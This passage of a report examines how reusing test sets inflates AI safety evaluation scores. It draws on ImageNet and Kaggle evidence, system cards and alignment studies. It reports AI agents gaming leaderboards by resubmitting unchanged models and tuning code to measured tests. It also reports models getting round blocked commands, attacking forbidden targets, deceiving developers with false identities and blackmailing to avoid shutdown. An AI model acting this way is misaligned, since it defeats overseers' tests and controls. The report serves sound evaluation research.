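By this formula, a model that scores 70% on the old images scores 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% scores 68.6%, so the better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1. On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69, so leads grow even more. Overfitting should have shrunk these leads, because later models had benefited from more rounds of feedback and so should have lost more accuracy on new images.

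Chance cannot explain the drop either, because it moves a score on 10,000 images by only about 1 point. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often hired annotators had matched each image to its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third. So the choice of images can produce a drop of this size, but it is less clear that it did, because annotators matched images to their labels slightly more often even in the hardest version than in the original test.

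Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse may have inflated every model's old score by about the same amount. The models' ranking would then stay the same, so someone could still use it to choose the best classifier. But a safety test often has to support a claim about the level of a score, such as that a model complies with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. That claim would be false if every model's failure rate were really 11 points higher, even though the ranking would not change.

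### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's format avoids the problem of matching difficulty because the organiser normally splits the test items at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for all the items without knowing which are which, and they see only their public scores until the competition ends. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

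The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score. In 29 of these, the average gap between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and it went in either direction about equally often. One of the five exceptions did not have a random split. The other four had very little test data: one had 90 public items, two had private sets of 100 and 209 items, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

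The best submissions are the most likely to have overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% in the four largest competitions. Public and private scores agreed closely in two of them. In the other two they differed by about 1 point, with the public scores higher in one and lower in the other. The competition with higher public scores had 59,657 public items and 24,532 submissions. On a yes/no test with the same number of items and submissions, the majority-vote attack would gain about 20 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because rival teams had no reason to pool their scores as a single attacker would.

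Under a stricter statistical test, gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but on such large tests even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with large gaps in some competitions.

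Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the system that led a search benchmark on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on a private set, depending on the measure. The private set had only 45 queries, too few to show whether the leader had overfitted or dropped by chance.

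### Why reuse did so little harm

Several explanations have some support, and all may be partly right. One is that models resemble each other. If two classifiers make the same mistakes, a test set that happens to favour one also favours the other, so trying the second gives a developer little extra chance of a lucky score.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet models by counting how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. The models agreed in this way on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. Similarity was also high among models from automated searches over settings and network designs for CIFAR-10.

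They calculated that, by the standard method, a test of 50,000 images is enough to estimate the accuracy of about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, with a 95% probability that every estimate is within 1 point. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. These figures apply to models that researchers fixed in advance. For models chosen adaptively, the proof needs an assumption about every model the researchers might have tried, which nobody can verify from the models they did try.

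Blum and Hardt suggest that developers respond mainly to clear improvements. This is harder to test because benchmark records do not show which scores influenced anyone. Recht and colleagues say their results support it only slightly more than the idea that standard training methods produce a limited range of models. The suggestion is also less convincing for tests with many criteria, because many more submissions can be the best at something, as Allouah and Duchi show.

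The number of possible answers, or classes, may matter too. Feldman and colleagues found, in proofs and experiments, that a test with more classes is harder to overfit. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may help to explain its results, but the number of classes cannot explain most of the Kaggle results. Forty of the 120 competitions used a score called AUC, which is normally for problems with two classes, and they also showed little overfitting. A safety test that grades each response as pass or fail would get little protection from its number of classes.

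### When AI models search for faster code

In Gallego's experiments on programs for graphics processors, a frontier model proposed every change. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked separately on 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. The test software kept a new version only if its score improved on a few measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes. It ran the held-out configuration only after the last round.

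Of the 53 programs that had gained at least 5% in speed, 16 (30%) failed on the held-out configuration. Ten of these ran slower than the original program, two gave wrong results, and four stayed within 2% of the original speed.

Gallego had an AI auditor work out the cause of each failure from the code, the measurements and the model's recorded explanations. The auditor applied fixed criteria and had to cite specific code or measurements for each verdict.

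| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | A program had fast code for the measured sizes and a slow fallback for the rest. It became almost three times as fast on the measured sizes, but ran at a quarter of its original speed on the held-out one. |
| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | A program became 36 times as fast, but a wrong constant made it fail on the held-out configuration. |
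| A strategy that suited only the measured data | 3 | A program became almost seven times as fast on evenly spread data, but gained only 2% when a few values dominated. |
| No room for improvement | 2 | A wave simulation became 26% faster on the measured sizes, but on the held-out size the original already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit. |

The last two failures were benign because the programs were better, but the held-out configuration could not measure the improvement. Excluding these two, the failure rate would be 26%.

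Four of the successes were also misleading, because the task descriptions had mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration and the models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed this information and reran the tasks, such code disappeared, except in one program that handled every likely case equally well. On the held-out configuration, another program ran at 2.3 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.7 times without it.

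A second AI auditor, which was not shown the first one's verdicts, agreed with it on the cause in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the program was gamed or benign in 18. The 30% figure is rough because Gallego ran each model once per task on one type of chip. It also does not estimate overfitting to a hidden safety test, because these programs could read which configuration they were running on.

### When AI agents search for safer models

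*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used safety tests and had better results. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

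Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which averaged about 200 test items each, and returned the scores without revealing any items. All five agents could see the results on a shared leaderboard and use them to plan the next attempt. They tried between 44 and 221 methods per behaviour. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

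The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed, averaged over the benchmarks in a way that rewarded improvement on all of them. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. Chen and colleagues then made three further checks:

- On a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.
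- In audits where another AI model invented new scenarios and conversed with the model for up to five turns, the chosen method did better than no training in almost every case.
- The gains on the held-out benchmark persisted when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers had chosen a method for the audits and the larger models by taking whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. That benchmark was therefore no longer an independent test of the chosen method, but the audits still were.

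The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. One team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) saw scores from only one benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The method closed 69% of the gap on one benchmark the team had not used and 2% on another, and on a third it did worse than no training. Three teams working on jailbreaks also used one benchmark each, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three unseen benchmarks. These failures may not be test-set overfitting, because a method might work on fresh items from the benchmark it was built for and still fail against other kinds of attack.

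The winning method also scored about the same in the audits as one from the middle of the leaderboard. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that returns were diminishing. Overfitting to the reused items would produce the same pattern.

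The winning scores are almost certainly somewhat inflated, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each was the best of about 150 noisy results. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% on one 200-item benchmark, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 59%. Averaging scores over several benchmarks reduces this inflation, as does any similarity between the methods.

The agents sometimes exploited this noise deliberately. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three on a leaderboard, and its method was already effective.

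In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The same kind of audit had guided the search, so this result is weaker evidence that the gains would carry over.

### What this means for safety tests

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from tests with many items per reported score. The largest of the Kaggle accuracy competitions had about seven public items per submission. Chen and colleagues' agents received roughly one score per item on a typical benchmark. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on a private set of 100 tasks, or 100 scores per task. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026),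 the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Restricting feedback may not prevent overfitting on such small tests, because *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that even the Ladder can lead to severe overfitting when there are few items.

Automated search also weakens some of the explanations for why reusing a test set can be harmless. Mania and colleagues mention that Zrnic and Hardt found better guarantees for analysts who cannot make full use of old results. Chen and colleagues' agents kept a file of everything they had tried and could read each other's findings. They also received a separate score for each benchmark, which gave them more feedback than a single record would. However, the agents often settled on similar methods, which may have limited how much they could overfit.

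The Anthropic study comes close to directly measuring overfitting to safety tests through scores alone, because the agents saw scores but no items. However, it lacks each method's score on fresh items of the same kind. Most of the held-out benchmarks differed from the reused ones in subject or format, so a smaller gain on them could be due to either overfitting or the difference between the tests. A method could also have overfitted heavily and still beaten the untrained model.

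Kaggle's design would provide the missing figure. The owner of a safety test could divide its items at random, give agents scores from one half only, and compare every method's results on the two halves at the end. This takes a lot of items. With 200 in each half and a failure rate of 5%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 3,800 items in each half.

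## How do developers and test owners ration access today?

Kaggle's organisers hold the test items while other people build the models, but frontier developers mostly hold their own safety tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a document describing its tests and safeguards. A developer in this position has to ration its own access, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

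The owner of a test can control when the items are written, who holds them, how often anyone runs the test, and how much of each result reaches the people developing the model. Developers describe in some detail when items are written and who holds them, but they publish very little about how often tests are run and how much of each result is shared, both of which a privacy-budget ledger would have to record.

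### Tests written after training

A test cannot influence a model that has finished training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two alignment tests that the company built after Astra finished training. The first concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. The test begins just after a block and checks whether the model tries to get around it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The second test presents an obstacle at work, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

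A third test is less strictly separated from training. OpenAI wrote it after earlier models misbehaved while attempting very hard hacking problems, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives models similar problems and plants an easier target that they are not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says that it built no training environments to target this test, although Astra's training did penalise cheating on other tasks.

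The first version of the card did not include some of this information. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and, according to the change log, clarified six days later which tests it had built after training. On 22 September, OpenAI added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, using slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the new version of the blocked-command test was 7.3%, compared with 5% on the old version.

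OpenAI's statement about timing covers only Astra. A test created after one model's training can still influence the next model if the people training the next model have seen the scores. To prevent this, a developer would have to write new tests for every release.

Developers can also guard against contamination by testing a model on items published after its knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, but OpenAI suspects that its training data included some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built an internal version containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. This rules out memorised answers to those items but doesn't limit how many times the company scores a model on them.

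### Keeping test material out of training

A developer can also keep an old test separate by training on different material. OpenAI used AI attackers to write its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data. If Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained against, it should do worse on that half.

OpenAI reports one refusal rate per category for both halves combined, so readers cannot compare them. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cyber prompts. Even in the worst case, where every failure came from the held-out attacker, Astra would have refused about 95% of that attacker's biology prompts and 83% of its cyber prompts. That is reasonable evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar attacker.

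The comparison with older models is less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the same biology prompts, but OpenAI points out that the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat past GPT models. Choosing prompts that an old model fails on makes that model look worse than it is.

Anthropic has a more general rule. Except where it clearly marks an exception, none of its alignment tests for Opus 5 uses the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, and many cover behaviour that training does not directly target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published a month earlier, contains the same rule. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards.)

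Anthropic's rule addresses contamination, but scores can leak information without any shared material, as in the majority-vote attack. A developer could fully follow the rule and still adjust its training after every score.

### The argument over Claude 4

Anthropic tests its models throughout training. It generally evaluates several checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, then judges the release candidate by that model's results and the trend across earlier checkpoints. It also ran alignment tests continuously during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Early results can reveal problems in time to fix them, but repeated testing also gives the developer many opportunities to fit the model to the tests.

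This practice led to a public exchange in 2025 about the Claude 4 system card. The critic nostalgebraist read the card as describing a loop in which Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints, used the results to guide training, and would release a model once it passed enough of them. Any model released this way will have passed the tests, so passing is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. The model might have learned the tested situations as special cases, or it might have passed by luck when other models from the same training process would often fail similar tests.

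The critic suggested that some tests should give feedback much less often, ideally only once, after all other work had finished. But the critic acknowledged that if the final test goes badly, the developer will presumably try to fix the model, and the test will then have guided training.

Two of the card's co-authors replied, giving their own views. One said that the description fitted only mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and that Anthropic had not iterated very hard against its alignment assessment. Much of that assessment also consisted of testers trying new approaches, so there was no fixed set of items to memorise. The co-author accepted that a developer could still keep changing the model until its best testers no longer found anything wrong, and that the model might then be fitted to those testers' methods rather than to particular test items.

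The other co-author conceded that the team had not kept training and testing completely separate, and had not set any test aside until the end. When a test had strongly informed training, the team gave more attention to other tests. The co-author also argued that testing early checkpoints is useful in itself, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development.

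Giving less weight to heavily used tests is sensible and amounts to an informal ledger. But the weights depend on staff remembering which results influenced which decisions, and nobody outside the company can check them. The co-authors also stressed that the assessment was never meant to be a full argument that the model was safe.

The 2026 cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5 state the rule about shared material, but their descriptions of the alignment tests omit each test's history of use. For the June card, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Its review described the draft as honest but noted that it omitted some problems staff had found and fixed during development. Readers therefore cannot tell which good results came only after a fix. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable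 but slightly too warm.

### What the published numbers count

System cards contain plenty of large numbers, but most of them count responses from a single model:

- Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would misuse its coding tools with 61 forbidden prompts and 61 permitted ones. It ran each prompt ten times, for 1,220 tests.
- In the automated audit of Opus 5, AI investigators held about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 scenario descriptions.
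- OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one scenario it recorded 10,000 ordinary runs and 20,000 control runs.

These figures help a reader judge the sampling error in a score, but they don't show how many scores the developer received. Apollo's 30,000 runs may have produced only two failure rates, while a developer who tested 100 checkpoints on 50 items each would have seen 100 scores from 5,000 responses.

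OpenAI does not state how many checkpoints it scored on the alignment, jailbreak and biology tests, or which results led to changes in training, in its accounts of those tests. A few details show that it did both to some extent. OpenAI writes that its simulated conversations about mental health "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance". It also ran at least one biology test on interim checkpoints, which came to light because of a flaw in the test.

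Each task in that test offered five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know how many would bind, but OpenAI found from transcripts that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". The final model still scored 0%, and OpenAI has retired the test.

The closest thing to a usage figure is an estimate that one measured part of the automated attacks on Astra's safeguards took 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. This gives some idea of the effort, but nobody could convert it into a number of scores or bits.

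The missing counts matter most for small tests. Anthropic reused its 61 forbidden prompts from its previous system card, along with 112 tasks that test for malicious computer use. Suppose the 61 prompts were a random sample of forbidden requests. If nobody had used them to shape the model, the limit from counting answers would put the measured refusal rate within 17 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% probability. After ten exact scores, the limit would be 75 points, which is practically no guarantee. Anthropic may have used these prompts so little that their scores are as reliable as scores on new prompts, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

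### When a score leads to a fix

Anthropic's June card gives an unusually clear example of a test result changing a product. The company tests whether hidden instructions on web pages can hijack a model that is using a browser. The test includes ten attacks in each of 129 simulated environments, which Anthropic never uses in training. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. With the safeguards then in use, 6.5% succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded in 25 of the environments.

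Anthropic responded by developing stronger safeguards. It tested them on the same 129 environments, and no attack succeeded. The safeguards also cut the number of environments where attacks succeeded against an older model, Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning turned on, from 60 to 7.

The test prompted the redesign of the safeguards, so zero failures in 129 environments does not strictly establish a statistical limit on the share of such environments that are vulnerable. If the safeguards had been designed without reference to the test and the environments were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence that the share was below 2.3%. As Anthropic says, the model had never trained on the environments, but the safeguards may fit them too closely, and checking this would take new environments. In July, Anthropic reported another score of zero in 129, for Opus 5 with its strongest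 safeguards.

Anthropic was right to fix the problem, and it let readers see what had happened by publishing the scores before and after. A rule against acting on test results would make tests useless for improving safety. But after a developer acts on them, it needs fresh items to find out how well the fix works.

Feedback to an attacker can instead make a model look more vulnerable than it is. Anthropic tests coding agents with an automated attacker that has practised on the same 40 scenarios in which it is later scored, with 200 attempts at each. If the attacker has overfitted to those scenarios, its score will overstate the model's vulnerability. OpenAI similarly told the outside red-teamers it had hired to look for jailbreaks which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. An auditor would need to know whether a score went to someone trying to break the model or make it pass.

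OpenAI rations scores in one of its capability tests, MLE-Bench Revised, which consists of 72 machine learning problems. An AI agent may submit up to three solutions to each problem and see how they score on the test data. This limit applies to the agent, and OpenAI describes no similar limit on how often its own researchers may score a model on the alignment tests.

### When developers retire a test

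Both companies retire tests mainly because models have become too good at them. OpenAI has dropped two cybersecurity tests (a set of hacking challenges and CVE-Bench) for this reason, and is considering dropping two of its biology tests. In June, Anthropic reported that its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases on an outside test of hidden instructions, but it kept the test because it had no good replacement. By the July card, it had switched to a newer test. It has also occasionally updated its browser test with harder environments and stronger attacks.

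Under the developers' approach, a test that models keep failing could stay in use for years while its scores shape one model after another. A privacy budget, by contrast, runs out regardless of the answers. High scores may mean that models have improved or that developers have fitted them to the test, and developers who retire the test without trying new items won't know which.

### Tests with outside owners

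An outside owner can enforce limits that a developer would otherwise have to impose on itself. The ARC Prize gave out roughly 10,000 scores on 100 hidden puzzles, but they went to many rival entrants, which probably limited the damage. A single developer would have exhausted any guarantee from counting answers after about 43 exact scores.

The ARC Prize now has two kinds of hidden set. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, where somebody could record the puzzles, so the organisers test them on a semi-private set. They reserve the fully private set for programs that run inside the contest without internet access. In the 2025 contest, each set had only 120 tasks. As in Kaggle's split between public and private scores, entrants saw their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest, and the private tasks decided the final ranking.

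Access to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is less even. The research group Epoch AI wrote 300 problems for it on commission from OpenAI. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Other developers had no such access. Epoch can use the holdout to check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the rest, but with only 50 problems the check can reliably detect only large differences. For a model that solves half of all the problems, the difference between its scores on the two parts has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so even a gap of 15 points could be chance.

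Users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, enter their own prompts, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one (Sayed and Schuldt, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2025), so it has no fixed items to hide. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4.

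Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high. Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints has the same effect, even when no hidden item has leaked. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena user data, which could help them train models to suit those users' tastes. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and defended pre-release testing as useful to developers.

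Some owners do not accept submissions at all. A research centre at Stanford runs MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, and chooses which models to test. Sayed and Schuldt report that 14 of the benchmarks are private, 7 require approval and 14 are public. Some are private because the data belongs to particular organisations or is restricted, so protecting validity is partly a side effect. A developer who does not hold the data for a private benchmark cannot score a hundred checkpoints on it and keep the best, but could do so on a public one. Sayed and Schuldt object that smaller laboratories and open-source projects may struggle to get their models tested on closed leaderboards.

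### Hazardous questions

Some test owners restrict access because the material is dangerous, and their rules often do little to keep test results valid. OpenAI tests its models on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It also has 60 unpublished questions on building biological weapons, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Keeping these questions off the internet protects the public and prevents accidental contamination, but OpenAI holds the questions and can run them as often as it likes.

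Another way to limit the danger is to choose safer items. For its newest biology tests, OpenAI used laboratory results that serve as substitutes for more dangerous work. In one test, a model must predict how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter the cells of various mammals. The original experiments used modified viruses that could not reproduce. Another test concerns viruses that infect only bacteria. The results were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised them.

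Secrecy can also be temporary. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, models try to break into 22 pieces of software, all but one of which contain flaws that were unknown to their makers. OpenAI is withholding the details while it reports the flaws. Once the makers have fixed and announced the flaws, the test items will be much less hazardous, but later models may learn the answers in training.

Government institutes can keep their own tests and tell developers only the results. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which AI models attacked real open-source projects. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. OpenAI's published summary includes examples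 of Astra's actions, such as inventing false identities to deceive software developers. These examples are much richer feedback than a score. The summary contains no rule on whether OpenAI may train on this feedback or whether the institute will reuse the scenarios.

Nuclear-risk testing appears to involve the tightest limit on feedback. According to the 2025 system card for Claude 4, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. This feedback reveals little about individual test items, so the arrangement probably also protects the test's validity. Anthropic does not publish the results, so the public learns less about this test than about almost any other.

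### What each practice discloses

| Practice | What the public can learn | What the published account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests after training (OpenAI) | Which tests came after Astra's training, and the results | Whether the scores will influence later models |
| Using a held-out attacker (OpenAI) | That it wrote half of the prompts, and the combined refusal rates | Separate refusal rates for each half |
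| Keeping training material out of tests (Anthropic) | The rule, and any exceptions that Anthropic marks | Which scores influenced training |
| Testing checkpoints during training (Anthropic) | That it happens throughout post-training | How many scores each alignment test returned |
| Fixing safeguards and retesting (Anthropic) | Scores before and after the change | Scores on fresh environments |
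| Retiring tests that have become too easy (both developers) | The reason, and sometimes the last scores | How often the developer used the test |
| Splitting hidden items (ARC Prize) | The size of each set, and the approximate number of scores on an older set | How much the scores influenced later entries |
| Withholding some solutions (FrontierMath) | Who holds the problems and solutions | How often OpenAI scores models on the problems it holds |
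| Allowing private variants (LMArena) | Outside researchers' count of the variants | The scores that companies chose not to publish |
| Refusing public submissions (MedHELM) | Which benchmarks are public, gated or private | Any use of the private data by the organisations that hold it |
| Giving only high-level feedback (US nuclear agency) | That the testing takes place | The questions, the results and the number of tests |

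## Which leaks would a count of evaluation runs miss?

Developers would fill the largest gap in their published accounts by stating how many scores each test had returned. But a test can also lose value without anyone scoring another model on it. The developer may train on scenarios like those in the test, people may read its items, or the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. An evaluation ledger, a record of each use of a hidden test and what it revealed, could include some of these leaks but not all.

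### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put a model in a fictional ethical dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train away such misbehaviour. The company measured progress with three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave, here by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

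Kutasov and colleagues first tried training data that imitated the three honeypot tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation, but misbehaviour on the honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the choice reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

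In another data set, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. With 3 million tokens, this set matched the honeypot results of an imitation set 28 times as large, and the model trained on the advice did best on overall misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. But the two sets differed in more than their similarity to the test. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that rewriting the honeypot rate was 19%.

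These two models would look the same in a count of runs, because each would appear as one more good score on the same honeypots. Writing the imitation scenarios required knowing what the tests were like, but it took no extra runs. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation scenarios, almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

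A ledger could list every training set written with a particular test in mind. Anthropic has disclosed, for example, that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are its only released models trained on the imitation scenarios. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* calls for third parties to confirm that Anthropic has not resumed training against its alignment tests. But there is no agreed unit for how closely training data resembles a test, so an auditor could read the ledger's entries for these training sets but could not add them to a total in bits.

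### Test items and the kind of test

The error in a safety score has two parts:

measured rate − rate in real use = (measured rate − rate on fresh items) + (rate on fresh items − rate in real use)

Privacy accounting and counting bits limit only the error tied to the particular items on the test, not the error that arises when that kind of test represents real use poorly. Suppose a developer trains a model on imitation scenarios, then runs an unused honeypot test of 1,000 items, and the model fails 3% of them. The failure rate on fresh honeypots is within about 4 points of that figure, as the limit from counting answers implies, but the model could still misbehave in 20% of other situations that matter.

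Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. That comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there before the training, but results on other benchmarks mostly followed the same pattern.

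Dividing test items at random, as Kaggle does, would not have exposed this kind of specialisation, because scores on both halves improved together. The owner needs a different kind of test to detect it.

A developer can learn to specialise in a test even if its owner never repeats a task. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an owner who draws new tasks from the same distribution in every round and shows them to the developer afterwards. The developer gradually learns what the owner tends to ask and specialises in it. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting loss to society is at most proportional to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks shown so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten shown per round, this fraction is 9% after ten rounds and 50% after 100. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the owner keep adding kinds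 of task that the test had neglected.

A ledger could record m by logging every task the developer sees. But for most safety tests, nobody knows N, because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might do harm.

### When learning the kind of test is the aim

Developers are supposed to learn from safety tests. If a test shows that a model helps with violent crimes, the test's owner presumably wants the developer to train the model to refuse such requests in general. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the kind of case tested is sensible when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one jailbreak. They objected to doing so with the blackmail tests because they saw blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure.

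Truong and colleagues' theory has the same condition. If the developer's expectations about the test match what matters in real use, preparing for the test is also the best way to serve the public.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how a reasonable fix can make a test less informative. According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the company is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising broken or impossible tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI's planted-target hacking test measures similar behaviour. A later model's perfect score on that test would therefore be weaker evidence about how it handles other temptations, even though the training may well make models safer.

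Whether such training spoils a test therefore depends on the claim the score has to support. After training against a jailbreak, a developer can still use fresh examples of it to show that the model resists that jailbreak. But the score is weak evidence of how well the model resists other attacks.

### Items that people see outside a scored run

A scored run also produces transcripts, which can reveal far more than the score. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using activity, including evaluation runs, and its system alerts staff who can stop the work. Developers also act on what they observe. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its report on the Hugging Face incident, which began during a cybersecurity evaluation, that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen.

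A single transcript can use up the whole allowance if leakage is measured by counting possible answers. A 1,000-token transcript, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, could contain about 16,600 bits, roughly the same as 1,700 exact scores on a 1,000-item test. This greatly overstates the damage, since most of the text concerns one item. It would make more sense for a ledger to record which items people had read and treat those items as exposed.

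Replacing only the items whose transcripts staff have read can introduce a bias, because staff are most likely to read transcripts of failures. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 items, staff read those 50 transcripts, and the owner replaces the 50 items with fresh ones. If the model behaves consistently, it will now fail on only two or three of the 1,000 items, so its measured failure rate will drop from 5% to about 0.25% although the model hasn't changed. The owner could avoid this by choosing at random which transcripts staff may read, or by replacing the entire test after an investigation.

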